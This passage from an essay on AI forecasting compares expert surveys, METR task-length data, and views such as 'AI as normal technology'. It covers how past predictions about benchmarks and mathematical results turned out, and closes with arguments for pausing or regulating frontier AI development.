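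A few more months of OpenAI's own data could seriously weaken the case for a slowdown. If the 80% length doubled twice on the same mix of tasks, without a matching increase in spending, it would be hard to argue that progress on real work had become much slower or more expensive.

### Present models already do a great deal

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put more weight on what happens after a model is released. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI with earlier general technologies such as electricity, and argues that AI's effects arrive only as fast as companies build reliable products and people reorganise their work around them.

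According to Newsroom America, Kapoor said in November that he welcomed METR's open-ended tasks, was not surprised that models fell short on them, and wanted much more work on the subject. His comment fits the view that high scores on tidy tasks are weak evidence of how models will perform in deployment, but it doesn't show that present models are good enough.

Some users already get a great deal from present models without waiting for better ones. Mowshowitz, in *AI #196*, mentions Eli Tyre, who built software over two months with a Claude subscription and 70 hours at the screen. Claude Fable estimated that it would previously have taken at least 7,000 hours and $500,000. That implies a hundredfold saving in hours, but it is a model's estimate of the cost of the work, and the software may be worth much less.

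In a more typical case, Colgate replaced its market research with simulated customers and claims 90% accuracy. Mowshowitz expects this to work well for any given question but warns that heavy optimisation would find products that score well in the simulation but don't appeal to real people. A sensible procedure, such as checking the most important answers with real customers, would address this problem.

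GDPx is the hardest evidence to reconcile with the view that adoption is the only serious limit. The models could search a simulated workplace, yet the best one completed only 12% of the work. Better tools might raise that figure considerably. But if a stronger model in the same workplace completed most of the tasks the old model had failed, and the old model with better tools did not, Narayanan and Kapoor's explanation would be insufficient for this kind of work.

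### Surveys and the definition of the goal

Surveys of experts give some support to the claim that AI needs new ideas. In March 2025 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics, in which 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI). However, they answered before language models won IMO gold, and "current approaches" is vague. Respondents may have differed on whether reinforcement learning counts as scaling or as a new idea.

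Small differences in wording can change forecasts substantially. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey that AI Impacts ran in late 2023 with 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. The combined forecast was a 50% chance by 2047 that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and a 50% chance by 2116 that machines could fully automate every occupation. An occupation is largely a collection of tasks, so the 69-year difference is hard to justify. Respondents may imagine something more demanding when they think of a whole job.

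When the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel in April and May 2026, it defined AGI more precisely, as a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. Assuming it did arrive by then, the experts' median date was 2050. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records at prediction, gave 2047.

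| Forecast | When made | Milestone | Date or probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey | Late 2023 | Every task | 50% by 2047 |
| AI Impacts survey | Late 2023 | Every occupation | 50% by 2116 |
| Kokotajlo | Early 2026 | Automated Coder | Median of mid-2028 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts | Spring 2026 | Every mainly non-physical occupation | Median of 2050, if before 2100 |
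| Patel | November 2026 | The best human experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Erdil | November 2026 | An intelligence explosion that yields AI more competent than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

When Erdil and Kokotajlo met, they agreed much more than Patel had expected. Kokotajlo puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 above 50%, while Erdil puts it at 20%. Erdil's 2040 forecast for full automation is about twelve years later than Kokotajlo's mid-2028 forecast for coding, but much of that gap might exist because the milestones differ.

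A better survey would separate when AI will gain an ability from what would happen if it did. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot, run with the Forecasting Research Institute, that took this approach. Participants were asked to suppose that AI matched top human researchers on various research tasks by 2027, and then to estimate the chance that progress would more than triple in speed. People can compare their answers even if they disagree about when AI will reach that level. However, the pilot had only eight experts and ten superforecasters, too few to represent the field.

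### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI scores on benchmarks. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley computer scientist, commissioned forecasts for MATH, a benchmark of contest problems. Forecasters expected a top score of about 13% by June 2022, but the actual score was about 50%. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would win IMO gold by 2025. Domain experts did a little better, at 8.6%.

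The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 2026 also came much earlier than forecast. Mowshowitz notes that in July the Metaculus forecast was still for a resolution in the 2040s. He thinks the forecast was partly stale, because many users don't update their predictions, but correcting for that would not have led anyone to predict 2026. In about a week after the proof, the chance of P versus NP being resolved before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50% on a prediction market. Mowshowitz calls the rise an overreaction, though he thinks the earlier price was too low.

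The mathematician David Bessis came much closer with a scenario he published in April, which he recalls in *Beyond the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026). In the scenario, an AI company would secretly assemble a strong team, spend a few billion dollars on the Riemann Hypothesis and produce a two-million-line Lean proof, all within a year. The real proof came after seven months and ran to 17 million lines. Bessis meant the scenario as a warning to mathematicians, and the passage he recalls gives no probability, so it doesn't show that he was well calibrated.

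Forecasts of what higher scores would bring have erred in both directions. Inside OpenAI and Google, the tasks that agents complete reliably are far shorter than the original *AI 2027* scenario projected. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's new model put full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) attributes much of the change to lower expectations of how much AI would speed up research before coding was fully automated. METR's findings at Anthropic eleven months later pointed in the opposite direction.

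Few people seem to have changed their minds because of the mathematical results alone. Patel cites the Navier–Stokes result among his reasons, but the wave of shorter forecasts in mid-November came after METR's report and before the Riemann proof. Marcus and LeCun kept their positions after the proof. Singal (2026), in *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman*, describes AI sceptics sharing a claimed refutation even after the Lean and Mathlib groups had declared full confidence in the proof. Singal, a journalist, has grown less sympathetic to such sceptics since March, but he attributes the change to his daily use of Claude.

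### "It aced the test, so little is left"

Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, argues that the mathematical results prove models are already intelligent enough for nearly everything, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals*. He says that AI surpassed the raw cognitive demands of everyday engineering and business when it aced the AIME in late 2024, and that the Riemann proof extends this to nearly every major human field. He grants that models still needed knowledge, context and know-how in other areas, but says that "lack of raw intelligence was not the bottleneck".

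The argument assumes that tasks have the same order of difficulty for models as for people. If they did, a model that could help prove the Riemann Hypothesis would easily do a junior associate's work on a private equity deal, but nearly every model scored zero on that work in GDPx. The order differed even within the 2025 IMO, where public models failed the problem that Chen rated easiest.

Missing context and know-how, which Wang treats as an exception, could also account for most failures. Suppose an assignment requires a model to reason correctly, find the right facts and judge what the client wants, and the model succeeds at these 60%, 50% and 50% of the time. If the three are independent, it completes the assignment 15% of the time. With perfect reasoning, it would still complete only 25%, even though reasoning would no longer be the bottleneck, as Wang says.

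### "It fails at simple work, so the test meant nothing"

Some people draw the opposite inference from failures like those LeCun lists, treating each clumsy mistake as evidence that a high score was meaningless. LeCun himself describes only a "rather strange kind of superintelligence" and does not call the mathematics meaningless.

These arguments rest on the assumption that a real ability must show in every task people find easy. We judge people in roughly this way, and would be surprised if a colleague who had proved a famous theorem could not file an expense claim. Models learn differently from people, and can be excellent at one part of a job while unable to do another.

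In the example above, perfect reasoning raises the success rate from 15% to 25%. The model still fails at most assignments, but it completes two thirds more of them, an improvement that a critic who looked only at the failures would miss. A list of the best model's failures can't show that a test is uninformative about some kind of work. That would require evidence that models with higher scores do the work no better than models with lower scores, which can happen, especially when a developer trains for the test.

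### Needed and desirable

Someone can believe that a goal requires stronger models and still want to delay building them. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expects very rapid progress soon and wants a pause until security and alignment, the work of making AI pursue what people intend, are in a much better state. The second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, sets out five things that AI legislation should include, according to thezvi. OpenAI's Pachocki has called for an industry-wide cap on AI development. Such limits would delay any goal that depends on a stronger model, but they would affect an office much less if better tools could meet its needs.
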